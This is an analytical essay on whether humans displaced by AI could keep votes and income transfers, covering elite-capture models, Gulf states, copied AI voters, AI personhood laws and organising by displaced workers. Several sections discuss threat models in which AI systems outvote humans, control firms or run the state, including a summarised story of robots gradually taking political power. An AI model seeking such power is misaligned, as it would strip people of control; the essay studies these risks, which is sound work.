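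Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain how an elite could get its way even though everyone can vote. In their model, a small elite and a large number of citizens compete in each period to set economic policy. Members of the elite can buy real power by lobbying, bribing officials, capturing parties or hiring armed men. Citizens could spend money too, but each has so little to gain that none does. They rely instead on the vote and on luck, because a large group sometimes manages to organise and sometimes doesn't. The elite wins if

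*φS* ≥ *v* + *η*

Here *S* is the elite's total spending, *φ* is the power each dollar buys, *v* is the citizens' luck, and *η* is the advantage citizens get from the vote. In a dictatorship, *η* is zero.

Suppose a million dollars buys one unit of power and the vote is worth ten units. When a dictatorship becomes a democracy, the elite can restore its old chance of winning by spending ten million dollars more. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the elite will spend exactly this much if money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Members of the elite keep spending until another dollar would bring them less than a dollar in expected gains. The vote raises the amount they must spend to reach that point, but doesn't make winning less valuable. Economic policy therefore favours citizens no more often than before, even though they have gained formal power.

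In this model, an elite is more likely to win when it has few members and a lot at stake. Displacement would give the owners a stronger reason to spend money opposing transfers, even as it gave the majority a stronger reason to vote for them. In the earlier example, the median voter's preferred tax rose from 30 to 90 percent as his income fell, so the owners would have about three times as much to lose.

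Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantations running on cheap labour through intimidation, lynching and, later, laws that took the vote away. The example applies only partly to AI, because the planters needed workers and wanted to keep their wages down, whereas the owners of AI-run firms would mainly want to avoid taxes.

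An elite can get the economic policies it wants without abolishing elections. In a second version of the model, ending democracy takes more power than winning a dispute over economic policy, so elections can continue for a long time while policy favours the elite. Under particular assumptions about luck, the elite may even win these disputes more often than it would in a dictatorship, because it spends heavily in the hope of ending democracy as well. Citizens still prefer democracy if it gives them enough public services that a dictatorship wouldn't.

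Elites don't always cancel out the vote, or democracy wouldn't have raised taxes by 16 percent. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to manufacturers in cities such as Birmingham and Manchester, and in 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high to the benefit of landowners. The wider franchise ended this farm support because it gave votes to people who were paying for it. But Acemoglu and colleagues report that a large extension of the vote in Italy in 1912 did little to change which parties sat in parliament. In parts of Maharashtra, in western India, powerful landlords still get favourable policies because they can influence how their workers vote. People who depended on an AI firm or a ruling party for their income might face similar pressure, though this is an inference from a very different economy.

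In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, modest democratic reforms may backfire by giving the elite more reason to fight them. But if the vote gives citizens a large enough advantage, a little spending has no chance of defeating them, and the elite may give up. Democracy can then become permanent, though this may depend on expectations, since an elite that expects to keep fighting may find it worthwhile to do so. Limits on what money can buy in politics would also help democracy last. Displaced humans therefore have a reason to pass such limits before their demands become expensive.

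### Would elites still tolerate elections?

The owners might prefer to abolish elections. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and argues that AI could weaken most of the causes. Some of these are the needs for soldiers and educated workers. Others concern performance, since democracies have tended to grow faster, win more wars and make better use of information than dictatorships. The Soviet Union's planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a future dictatorship do so.

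Von Knebel also explains why rich people have tolerated elections even though the poor could vote to tax them. When the rich can move their capital abroad, governments can't tax it very heavily, so democracy costs the rich less. They have more reason to oppose elections when their wealth is stuck in one place, as oil is. If AI firms can easily leave, displaced humans may keep elections but raise little money from taxes. If the firms can't leave, a majority could vote for a 90 percent tax, which would give the owners a strong motive to stop people from voting.

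Public ownership might avoid the choice. Acemoglu and colleagues mention Dunning's (2008) idea that elites have less reason to oppose democracy when government revenue comes from natural resources rather than taxes on their income. A state that already owned a large share of the AI industry could pay people without first taking the money from anyone. But it would have to acquire that share while the owners were still willing to sell or too weak to refuse.

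The strength of von Knebel's argument is hard to judge, because modern democracy is young, so there are few cases to learn from, and a review of many causes can't show how much each one matters. For example, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites extended the vote, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not especially democratic. That is weak evidence, since people can threaten a government with strikes and mass protests without owning guns. More worryingly, the review cites Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that only about one in five democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid collapse. Economic development makes a slide less likely to begin, but doesn't help to stop it.

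### Citizens of Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait

Von Knebel suggests that rulers who no longer need their people might still provide for them, as Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be very stable. Citizens of the richest Gulf states already live in some ways like humans in an AI-run economy. They are a minority of residents, foreigners who can't vote do most of the work, and the government gives citizens a great deal. These are approximate figures for the mid-2020s:

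| | Residents | Citizens' share | National elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 3 million | About a tenth | Held once for part of an advisory and legislative council, in 2021; ended after a referendum in 2024 |
| UAE | 11 million | About a tenth | For half of an advisory council, with voters from lists that the rulers draw up |
| Kuwait | 5 million | Just under a third | For a parliament with real powers, until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years |

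The shares for Qatar and the UAE are estimates, because neither government regularly publishes the number of its citizens. The UAE's official figure for 2010 was about 950,000.

Citizens of all three countries pay no personal income tax. They get free or very cheap schooling and health care, and help with housing. Many also have secure government jobs, which can be partly a transfer when the pay is high and the work is light. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state.

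Governments can afford this partly because so few residents qualify. If oil and gas bring in 20,000 dollars a year per resident and citizens are a tenth of residents, that comes to 200,000 dollars per citizen. Similarly, if AI systems did most of the work and had no claim on public money, a large output would support comparatively few humans. The systems would need chips and electricity, just as foreign workers need wages, but the rest of the output would be available for people.

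It is less clear that votes won these transfers. Kuwait's parliament could question and remove ministers, and its members often pressed for more generous benefits, including relief on citizens' bank loans. But Qataris and Emiratis also received large transfers, though they had almost no formal power. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about 3,500 dollars, and free basic food for more than a year. Qatar raised the pay of its civilian state employees by 60 percent that year. Both responses suggest that rulers wanted to keep citizens loyal whether or not they could vote.

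The most important difference from an AI-run economy is who controls the state. In all three countries, ruling families govern and command the police and the army. These families are human citizens who rely on other citizens to staff ministries and help keep order. Foreigners do most of the work but don't govern. If elected humans kept control of AI, people could be in a stronger position than Gulf citizens, because they could remove a government that stopped paying them. If a few owners controlled the state, they would resemble the ruling families but might not need other people's loyalty. If AI systems ran the state, the comparison would fail, because the workforce would also be the government.

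Ownership differs too. Gulf governments control the oil and gas, so they don't have to tax a private owner to get the money, and nobody can move an oil field to a country with lower taxes. Private investors own most of today's AI firms, and they could move much of their business abroad.

Gulf citizens also depend on the state to decide who counts as a citizen. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. Qatar grants citizenship to very few foreigners. If it gave all residents an equal claim to its gas income, each current citizen's share would fall by about nine-tenths. Giving AI systems votes and a claim to public money could reduce humans' share in the same way.

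## If AI systems or the firms they run could vote

AI systems could outnumber humans without outvoting them, just as foreigners in Qatar outnumber citizens but cannot vote. Humans would become a minority of voters only if lawmakers or judges extended the vote to AI systems, or to the firms that AI systems run. No country has given AI systems the vote, and very few places give it to firms. But even if only a few AI systems or firms could vote at first, their number might grow, because anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system.

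### Voters who can be copied

One person, one vote works partly because nobody can produce voters quickly. A party that tried to outbreed its rivals would have to wait about 18 years for the children to reach voting age, and some of them would vote for the other side. But the owner of an AI system could copy it in minutes, and the copies would start out with identical opinions.

If a country has *H* human voters and an owner runs *C* copies that are entitled to vote, the copies' share of the vote is

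*C* / (*H* + *C*)

With 100 million human voters, 200 million copies of an AI system would hold two thirds of the vote. Their owner might need far fewer to win a single election. If 51 million people supported a tax on AI firms and 49 million opposed it, a little over 2 million copies could defeat it.

These votes might also be cheap. If running a copy long enough to register and vote cost 100 dollars, 200 million copies would cost 20 billion dollars. An owner who expected to pay even 1 percent of the 4-trillion-dollar transfer in Anthropic's extreme scenario, or 40 billion dollars, would save money by creating a majority instead.

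Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control transfer payments and the whole system of property rights. If copies had an equal claim to a basic income, they would also shrink each person's payment, just as sharing gas income with all residents would shrink each Qatari's share. A tenth of the original payment could be plenty for a mind that needs only electricity and computer time, but a human probably couldn't live on it.

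Being outnumbered isn't always fatal, as farmers have shown. If humans hold a share *h* of the vote, less than half, and all vote the same way, they win when the share of other voters who join them is greater than

(1/2 − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

If humans had a third of the vote, they would need the support of just over a quarter of the AI systems to form a majority. Farmers with 2 percent of the vote need about 49 percent of everyone else, and they can often get it because other voters are divided over other issues. Copies of a single AI system would probably vote the same way, so humans would get either all of their votes or none. The farm precedent therefore applies to a human minority only if AI voters disagree with one another roughly as much as people do. This is an inference, since nobody has studied such an electorate.

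### Robots with rights

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which robots gain legal rights and eventually outvote humans. The trouble starts when people grow fond of robots because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots are sentient, and many robots argue fervently that they are, because people trained or asked them to.

Some politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend. The economy improves, and some countries let AI systems run for office. Some places ban owning sufficiently intelligent robots, which they consider a form of slavery. When food runs short, humans protest without effect.

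The story is useful because it doesn't require anyone to plot against humanity. Each step looks kind or sensible to the people who take it. But Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why the robots would vote together or be so callous. Their robots join unions and pledge their earnings to charity, so at least a few would presumably care about a famine. The story would be more convincing if most robots were copies of a few models, because one model's indifference to farmland could then become the majority opinion.

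### Ways to keep humans from being outvoted

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify the principle of one person, one vote.

Governments could regulate the creation of new minds with a quota, or require a bond that covers each new mind's needs. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept similar rules for themselves if they could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. A bond would prevent owners from creating destitute minds, but it might not stop them from creating minds for their votes. At 10,000 dollars per copy, an owner would have to deposit 2 trillion dollars to create 200 million copies, which is a serious obstacle. But the owner might get the deposit back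 if the copies could support themselves.

A quota would have to be very strict. If a country began with 1 million AI voters and allowed their number to grow by 10 percent a year, it would have about 100 million after 48 years. The government would also have to find illegal copies, which Bostrom and Shulman accept would mean monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies to reduce the incentive to make them. A government with these powers could also decide which of its opponents' copies were illegal.

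Strict limits on copying would also sacrifice one of the main economic attractions of AI, the ability to copy a good worker. A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion of democracy among copied minds, argued that giving every copy a vote would either hold back useful copying or lead to a huge majority of copies without votes.

Another possibility is to give each lineage one vote. A person who made 999 copies of herself would share one vote with them, so each would have a thousandth of a vote and copying would bring no electoral advantage. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a being that can divide and merge at will. It could win an election by dividing beforehand if every copy got a full vote. But if the copies shared one vote, those that wanted independent lives would have almost no representation unless they merged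 again, which might be much like dying.

Lineage voting also requires someone to decide where one lineage ends and the next begins. An owner who couldn't gain votes by copying a system could train a million slightly different ones and claim that each was a separate lineage. Counting all of one company's systems as a single lineage would prevent this, but it would give one vote to what might be billions of minds with different interests.

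A country could instead reserve some seats in parliament for human voters to fill, much as many countries give rural areas extra seats. But if humans filled only 20 of 100 seats, the other 80 members could outvote theirs. Humans would need a veto, perhaps through a second chamber of their own. A veto could stop a majority from abolishing an existing basic income, but it couldn't force the majority to create one or to raise it as the economy grew.

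The majority might also abolish the reserved seats. When Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, its constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites, a small minority who owned much of the best land. The constitution protected these seats for seven years, and parliament abolished them in 1987, as soon as the protection ran out. The seats were a legacy of white rule, and few people outside the minority thought them fair. AI voters might take the same view of seats reserved for humans.

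Shulman and Bostrom suggest avoiding this by making sure that most digital minds want to keep the arrangement. Engineers would design them to have good lives and to support certain privileges for humans, and these minds would help design their successors in the same way. This may be the only remedy that works once humans are a minority. But it relies on the same technique that made copied voters dangerous, since whoever designs the minds decides how they vote. Shulman and Bostrom also worry that it may be wrong to engineer a mind to consent.

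### Should AI systems have political rights?

It would be simpler never to let AI systems vote. Whether that would be fair depends on what they are like.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) build on the philosopher John Rawls's view that people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people accept fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither power requires feelings or consciousness, so a system with both would be a person even without them, and in principle would be owed the vote. They don't think today's AI systems have these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless someone sets out to build them in.

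Yet they reject simply adding such persons to the electoral roll. They see no clear way to count the persons in a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies, so they can't say how many votes it should have. They wonder whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, as two peoples do. AI systems could then never outvote humans. But if the AI systems' society had most of the wealth, any help it gave to humans would be foreign aid.

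*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues for political rights using the example of Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind is much like an adult human's. Emma lives under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or make contracts. The company that built her also stops her from developing political opinions because they might annoy its customers. If Emma has the same interest in politics as anyone else, denying her the vote seems to wrong her. But being subject to the law doesn't by itself earn someone a vote, since children and foreign residents are subject to it too. Emma's case is stronger than theirs because she will never come of age and has no other country to vote in.

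There is also a practical argument for letting AI systems vote that doesn't depend on what they deserve. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that taking part in elections might bring AI agents closer to human norms of civic duty. This is speculative, and the same article raises a more concrete objection, that a single company could create very large numbers of voters. It opposes a general ban on AI personhood and argues that a narrower ban on AI voting would deal with that danger better.

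The fairness argument is hard to dismiss if systems like Emma ever exist. But it supports giving a say to Emma, not her owner, and nobody has yet found a good way to do that without the risk that her owner ends up with 200 million votes.

If expert forecasts are right, human voters would probably refuse at first to let AI systems vote. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what people would think once computers with subjective experience existed. The median forecast was that half of citizens would want such minds to have basic protection from harm, and 30 percent would want them to have civil rights beyond that.

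### A person in law, an owner and a voter

A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law. A government can make something a legal person and let it own property without giving it the right to vote.

| | Legal person | Can own property | Can vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | In a few places |
| AI system in the US | No | No | No |

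American companies have had some of the constitutional protections of persons since a railway case in 1886, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. No company has since gained the right to vote in congressional elections, so personhood needn't lead to the vote, though companies do influence elections in other ways. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, still expects AI personhood to get some political recognition eventually. Law develops by analogy, and lawyers could use the rights of corporations to argue for rights for AI.

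Some writers want AI systems to have property but not necessarily votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. If AIs owned property, courts could also penalize those that broke the law by taking it away. An AI's property could be taxed to support displaced humans, but if the AI could also vote, it could help decide whether to impose that tax.

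US states have moved towards refusing all three. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. Four of the bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, though it also covered AI. The bills of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on AI. Several bar AI systems from acts such as marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. Ohio's bill provides that "no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2.

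These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal rights in those states anyway. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising such rights. The Regulatory Review criticises them for having no expiry date and argues that legislators should have to renew them, perhaps every ten years. But a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, so these laws would protect humans only while most legislators supported them.

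These laws also leave a large gap because, as AI Frontiers notes, they don't address whether AI systems can run a corporation. If they can, an AI that isn't a legal person could control a company that is one, and use all the company's rights to own property and make contracts. Where companies can vote, the AI might control that vote too.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He didn't discuss elections, but an AI without rights has no right to vote. In an encyclical earlier that year, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recount, he wrote that AI lacks a moral conscience and can't bear responsibility for consequences. This contradicts their own view that a machine could acquire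 a sense of justice.

### Places where businesses vote

The City of London, the old financial district, has its own local government, and businesses appoint most of its voters. According to BBC's *The City*, a business with up to nine workers can appoint one voter. One with up to 50 can appoint a voter for every five workers, and a larger one can appoint ten voters plus another for every 50 workers beyond the first 50. A firm with 45 workers therefore gets 9 voters, and a firm with 5,000 gets 109.

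About 8,600 people live in the City and roughly 680,000 work there, according to *Polls Open for the Square Mile* (Nicholson and Gilling, 2025). Business voters make up about two thirds of the electorate. Democracy Club (2024) reports that in 2017 one councillor estimated that her ward, which had four councillors, had only four residents.

Businesses seem to make little use of this power. Wright's *Limited competition in City of London elections this year* describes many seats with only one candidate, and some candidates elsewhere in the City need fewer than a hundred votes to win. Business wards mostly elect independents. In 2025, Labour won seven seats, all in residential wards, according to PubAffairs Network. Residents do feel outvoted. One told City Matters, in *Central London residents warn against giving them less of a say*, that "we are swamped by the business vote."

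The City's system wouldn't necessarily help AI-run firms. A firm chooses which of its workers can vote, but the ballot is secret, so it can't be sure how they vote. The number of voters also depends on the number of workers, so a firm that had replaced nearly all its staff with AI would get only one vote at most of its offices, however rich it was.

In 2014, the New South Wales parliament gave each eligible business in Sydney's city centre two votes in council elections and made voting compulsory for them. Critics saw this as an attempt to remove the lord mayor, Clover Moore, an independent who was popular with residents. The number of business voters rose from about 1,700 in 2012 to about 23,000 in 2016, but Moore won that year with a larger share of the vote than before. Either many businesses liked her or they were too few to change the result. The state parliament abolished the two-vote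 system in 2023.

Hong Kong is a more worrying case, because its businesses vote for a legislature that sets taxes. Until 2021, half the seats belonged to "functional constituencies", most of which represented industries and professions. In some of these, the voters were companies. A motion from an ordinary member needed a majority in each half of the legislature, so members from the functional constituencies could block a proposal that most directly elected members supported. Firms with a veto like this could stop a transfer without a majority of all votes.

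Some towns in Delaware let companies that own property there vote in town elections. One is Fenwick Island, a beach resort with a few hundred residents, where trusts that own property can vote too. The city of Seaford tried to adopt a similar rule in 2023. About 230 companies and trusts would have qualified, and about 340 people had voted in the city's last election. Delaware's House of Representatives approved the change, but the state Senate didn't.

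The closest thing so far to an owner with copied voters was in Newark, Delaware, where one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of 31 companies in a 2018 referendum on city borrowing. Forming a company in Delaware costs little more than 100 dollars, so the only real limit was that each company had to own a property in the city. An AI-run firm could set up thousands of such companies and might find ways to divide its land among them. Newark later stopped companies from voting, which was easy while people still cast nearly all the votes.

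## Whether displaced people could organise

Even if humans keep every vote, elections only decide who holds office. Farmers also have organisations that lobby officeholders between elections, and premise 3 assumes that displaced humans would have similar organisations.

Farmers share an occupation, own land that keeps them in one place, and often belong to associations that have collected dues for decades. A former radiologist, a former truck driver and a graduate who has never found a job share no employer or trade, and nobody has a list of their names. Displacement also removes the workplace, where people could most easily have met and organised, and the payroll from which unions collect dues.

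Retired people have organised without a workplace. AARP, the main American lobby for people over 50, has roughly 38 million members, many of whom joined for insurance and discounts. But insurers pay AARP to use its name because its members have money to spend. People living on a small basic income would be less attractive customers, so an organisation of displaced people would find AARP's model harder to copy.

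### One member's share of the winnings

Suppose every 1,000 dollars of lobbying wins a group an extra 10,000 dollars, which its *n* members share equally. A member who spends 1,000 dollars on lobbying then gets back

10,000 / *n*

Suppose a member of a group can spend 1,000 dollars on lobbying that would win the group 10,000 dollars, split equally among its members. In a group of five, she gets back 2,000 dollars, so she would lobby even if nobody helped her. In a group of 20, she gets back only 500, so she would rather free-ride, although the group as a whole would gain ten times what she spent. She would get back 0.4 cents if the group were everyone with one of the 2.6 million US farm jobs, and 0.006 cents if it were 170 million displaced workers.

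A larger group might win enough in total to keep each member's payment the same. But the total cost would grow with the group, giving the payers more reason to resist, so each dollar of lobbying would probably achieve less.

By this arithmetic, farmers shouldn't have been able to organise either, since nobody spends 1,000 dollars to get back less than a cent. But a group can get around this problem if some members have much larger shares than others. A company that grew a fifth of a country's sugar would get 2,000 of the 10,000 dollars, so it would gain even if it paid for all the lobbying itself. A universal income pays everyone the same amount, so no recipient would have such a large share.

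Landlords and supermarkets might lobby for a basic income, because they would receive much of what displaced people spent. Food companies have lobbied alongside farmers in much the same way. But these businesses would be unreliable allies. In Saint-Paul's model, the makers of necessities oppose a basic income because everyone already buys from them.

### What laid-off factory workers received

American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports are a useful comparison because they were a small enough group that the rest of the country could easily have afforded to compensate them. In *China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual pay fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident, or $113 per worker. The number of working-age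 adults lies between the number of workers and the number of residents, so transfers replaced roughly a tenth to a fifth of the lost pay.

Very little of that money came from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme meant for these workers. TAA paid for retraining and longer income support for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Autor and colleagues estimate that it supplied 23 cents of the 58 dollars. Medical benefits, pensions and disability insurance supplied far more. About one in ten of those who lost work went onto federal disability insurance.

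*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but that the hardest-hit places still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. Transfers still offset only a minimal share of the losses. Most of them came through Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes for older and disabled people, so factory workers were mostly relying on benefits that other groups had won.

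TAA was fairly generous to the few who got it. Workers could collect income support for up to 130 weeks, including ordinary unemployment benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Those over 50 who took a worse-paid job could get half the difference between their old and new wages, up to 10,000 dollars over two years. But a group of workers first had to petition the government and show that foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to their job losses.

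Congress gave Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers 540 million dollars in its last year of full operation, about 3 dollars per American worker, and then let it lapse. The government has accepted no new groups of workers since 1 July 2022. By March 2025, petitions covering 192,296 workers were pending, but the law no longer allowed the government to investigate them, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). A budget document, OpenOMB's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances*, shows about 32 million dollars for the programme in the 2025 financial year.

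In December 2025, by contrast, the Trump administration announced $12 billion in one-time payments to farmers facing disrupted markets and high costs, according to USDA's *Farmers First*. That is about 22 times TAA's last full budget. The administration used an existing law that USDA administers, so it did not need to ask Congress for a new programme.

### Why they won less than farmers

A burden of 3 dollars per worker was too small to provoke much opposition, so TAA is evidence against the idea that a transfer survives just because it is cheap. TAA also needed defenders. Congress had usually renewed it together with laws that opened up trade, which suggests that its supporters included people who were willing to compensate the losers in order to get trade deals. In 2021 the two parties disagreed about trade legislation, as Roll Call's *Democrats, Republicans take recess as workers’ trade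 aid shrinks* (2021) reports, and the renewal stalled. The House later passed an extension twice as part of larger bills, but neither became law. In March 2026 a member of Congress drafted another bill to revive the programme.

Ownership probably matters too. A farmer who owns a farm suffers when its income falls, but a factory's owners can close it, import the same goods from China and make more profit than before. The workers may then lose their most powerful ally just when they need it.

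Workers who leave an industry also leave its lobby. *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (Brainard and Verdier, 1993) models how protection leads to more protection by keeping workers in the industry. Suppose an industry has 10,000 workers, and half would leave without a tariff but only a fifth with one. The tariff leaves 8,000 people to lobby for the next tariff, instead of 5,000. In the model, protected industries therefore shrink ever more slowly and never finish adjusting. Farmers got support early enough to benefit from this process. Laid-off factory workers had already left their industry when the US began putting tariffs on many Chinese goods in 2018, and those tariffs mainly helped factories that were still open.

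Displaced humans can't leave in this way, since a person who loses a job to AI and can't find another is still human. Their numbers would grow as automation spread, and they would keep their reason to lobby. But Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) argued in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that declining industries lobby harder because no newcomers enter and erode their gains. Displaced people would lack that protection, because newly displaced people would keep joining them.

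Being unable to leave is also a smaller advantage than it looks, because many factory workers were stuck as well. Autor and colleagues found that 86 percent of the net loss of manufacturing jobs from Chinese competition appeared as a fall in overall employment. Among people born in the US, only those aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. The hardest-hit towns therefore had many people who lived near one another, were out of work for years and shared a grievance. That lasting reason to organise was evidently not enough, since they didn't build a lobby that could save a 540-million-dollar programme.

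### When a strike costs the employer nothing

Organised workers can stop production, which most lobbies can't do. Suppose a worker earns 300 dollars a day and produces goods worth 500, so a strike costs her employer 200 dollars a day. If AI could do her job for 400 dollars, the employer could switch to AI and lose only 100 dollars a day. If AI could do it for 300, the strike would cost the employer nothing, even if people were still doing all the work when the strike began.

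Strikes would therefore lose their force before workers lost their jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023, when studios still needed people to write scripts. Workers who waited until AI could do their job as cheaply would have no leverage, and a strike might only persuade their employer to replace them sooner.

Some workers, such as the electricians who wire data centres, would keep this power for longer. They could in principle strike on behalf of everyone else, but they would be risking wages that the AI boom had raised higher than ever. Since 1947, US law has also restricted strikes in support of workers at other companies.

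People without work could withhold rent or loan repayments instead of labour. That would hurt landlords and banks, but it would put little pressure on an AI-run firm that sold mostly to other firms. They would also risk eviction, with no wage to rent another home.

### What could make organising easier

Voting takes much less coordination than lobbying. A voter gives up perhaps an hour and doesn't need to know any other voter. People have a reason to free-ride here too, because one vote almost never decides an election, but many vote anyway out of habit or duty. Displaced people could do the same if a party or a ballot measure offered them the transfer they wanted.

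AI assistants could make the rest of politics cheaper by finding people with the same problem, reading a 900-page bill overnight, and telling each person how their representative voted on it. But this alone wouldn't end free-riding. If an assistant did 1,000 dollars' worth of lobbying for 1 dollar, the person who paid would still get back only 0.006 cents in a group of 170 million.

Assistants might help more by making conditional promises practical. A million people could each tell an assistant to give 10 dollars only if all the others did. Nobody would then waste money on a campaign too small to succeed. In 1998 Tabarrok proposed adding a bonus of, say, a dollar for everyone who had pledged if the campaign fell short. People who expected failure would then have a reason to sign up, which would make failure less likely. The scheme works less well when people expect the campaign to reach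 its target without them, and it needs somebody rich enough to guarantee the bonuses.

AI would help other lobbies too, and could make some kinds of protest less persuasive. A legislator who gets 50,000 handwritten letters knows that 50,000 people cared enough to write them. If assistants can write such letters in seconds, she learns much less from getting 50,000 of them.

The best-organised workers might campaign for laws that protect their own jobs rather than for transfers to everyone displaced. A 2026 Econlib opinion piece gives the example of German tax consultants, who earn their living from a complicated tax code. If AI could do tax returns cheaply, the consultants would have less money for lobbying, but the article expects them first to demand a law requiring a human professional to approve every AI-written return. Such a law would not help displaced workers in other occupations,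 such as truck drivers. Professional associations have the members, money and experience that a general movement would need, but they may use up these resources on rules like this.

### How widely people share the grievance

Concern about AI extends well beyond people who have lost their jobs to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a US poll from September 2026 in which 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting American workers a priority. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many of the people who want action don't see a party that would deliver it. Democrats are also more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent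 of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Specific transfers are popular too. In a survey of 1,690 adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, as Sanders has proposed (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc notes that the wording of such questions can affect the result.

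CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) used a harder test, giving people short arguments for and against 79 economic policies and then making them choose a side. More people supported than opposed 61 of them. But CSAIP is a policy group that develops such proposals, and a sentence of counterargument is much milder than a real campaign. Training and other help with finding work were more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership. TAA offered that sort of help and still lapsed, so broad approval in a survey is weak evidence that displaced people could keep a programme running.

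### Forty-one votes on data centres

The clearest recent case of people organising against the AI industry concerns data centres, which house the computers that run AI. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against the industry.

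Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews for industrial projects. Some of the votes were only advisory.

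Ordinary residents did much of the organising. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77 percent of voters opposed data centre development. An organiser in northern Florida heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Other voters worried about water, noise, land or local control. These votes show that people can beat the AI industry at the ballot box, but job losses to AI don't appear to have been a main motive, so the votes don't show that displaced workers can organise. Opponents' near-perfect record also exaggerates their strength, because they are most likely to collect signatures where they expect to win.

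Stopping a data center is much easier than winning a permanent transfer. The residents of a small town know one another, and they would all hear the cooling fans. They may lose some jobs and property tax revenue by voting no, but blocking the project doesn't require a tax increase. The company can build elsewhere, so it has little reason to fight hard over any one town. AI firms couldn't avoid a national tax by moving to the next county, and they would have far more at stake.

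Opponents of a building also need to win only once. Suppose a data centre needs five separate approvals, and opponents have a 30 percent chance of defeating it at each stage. If the stages are independent, the chance that it survives all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the opponents win about 83 percent of the time. If a bill to create a basic income also had to pass five stages, such as committees, both houses of Congress and the president, with the same chance of defeat at each, its supporters would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. They would then have to defend the payments in later budgets, whereas a company that has built its data centre elsewhere is unlikely to come back.

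Blocking a data centre brings residents no income, but a town with the power to block one could give its consent in return for a yearly payment to each resident. If most towns did this, AI firms would have to share some of their profits to keep growing. This might be the closest thing to a strike that people without jobs have. It has the same weakness as a strike that some workers refuse to join, because a company turned away by 40 towns can build in another.

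## Whether AI-run firms could organise against transfers

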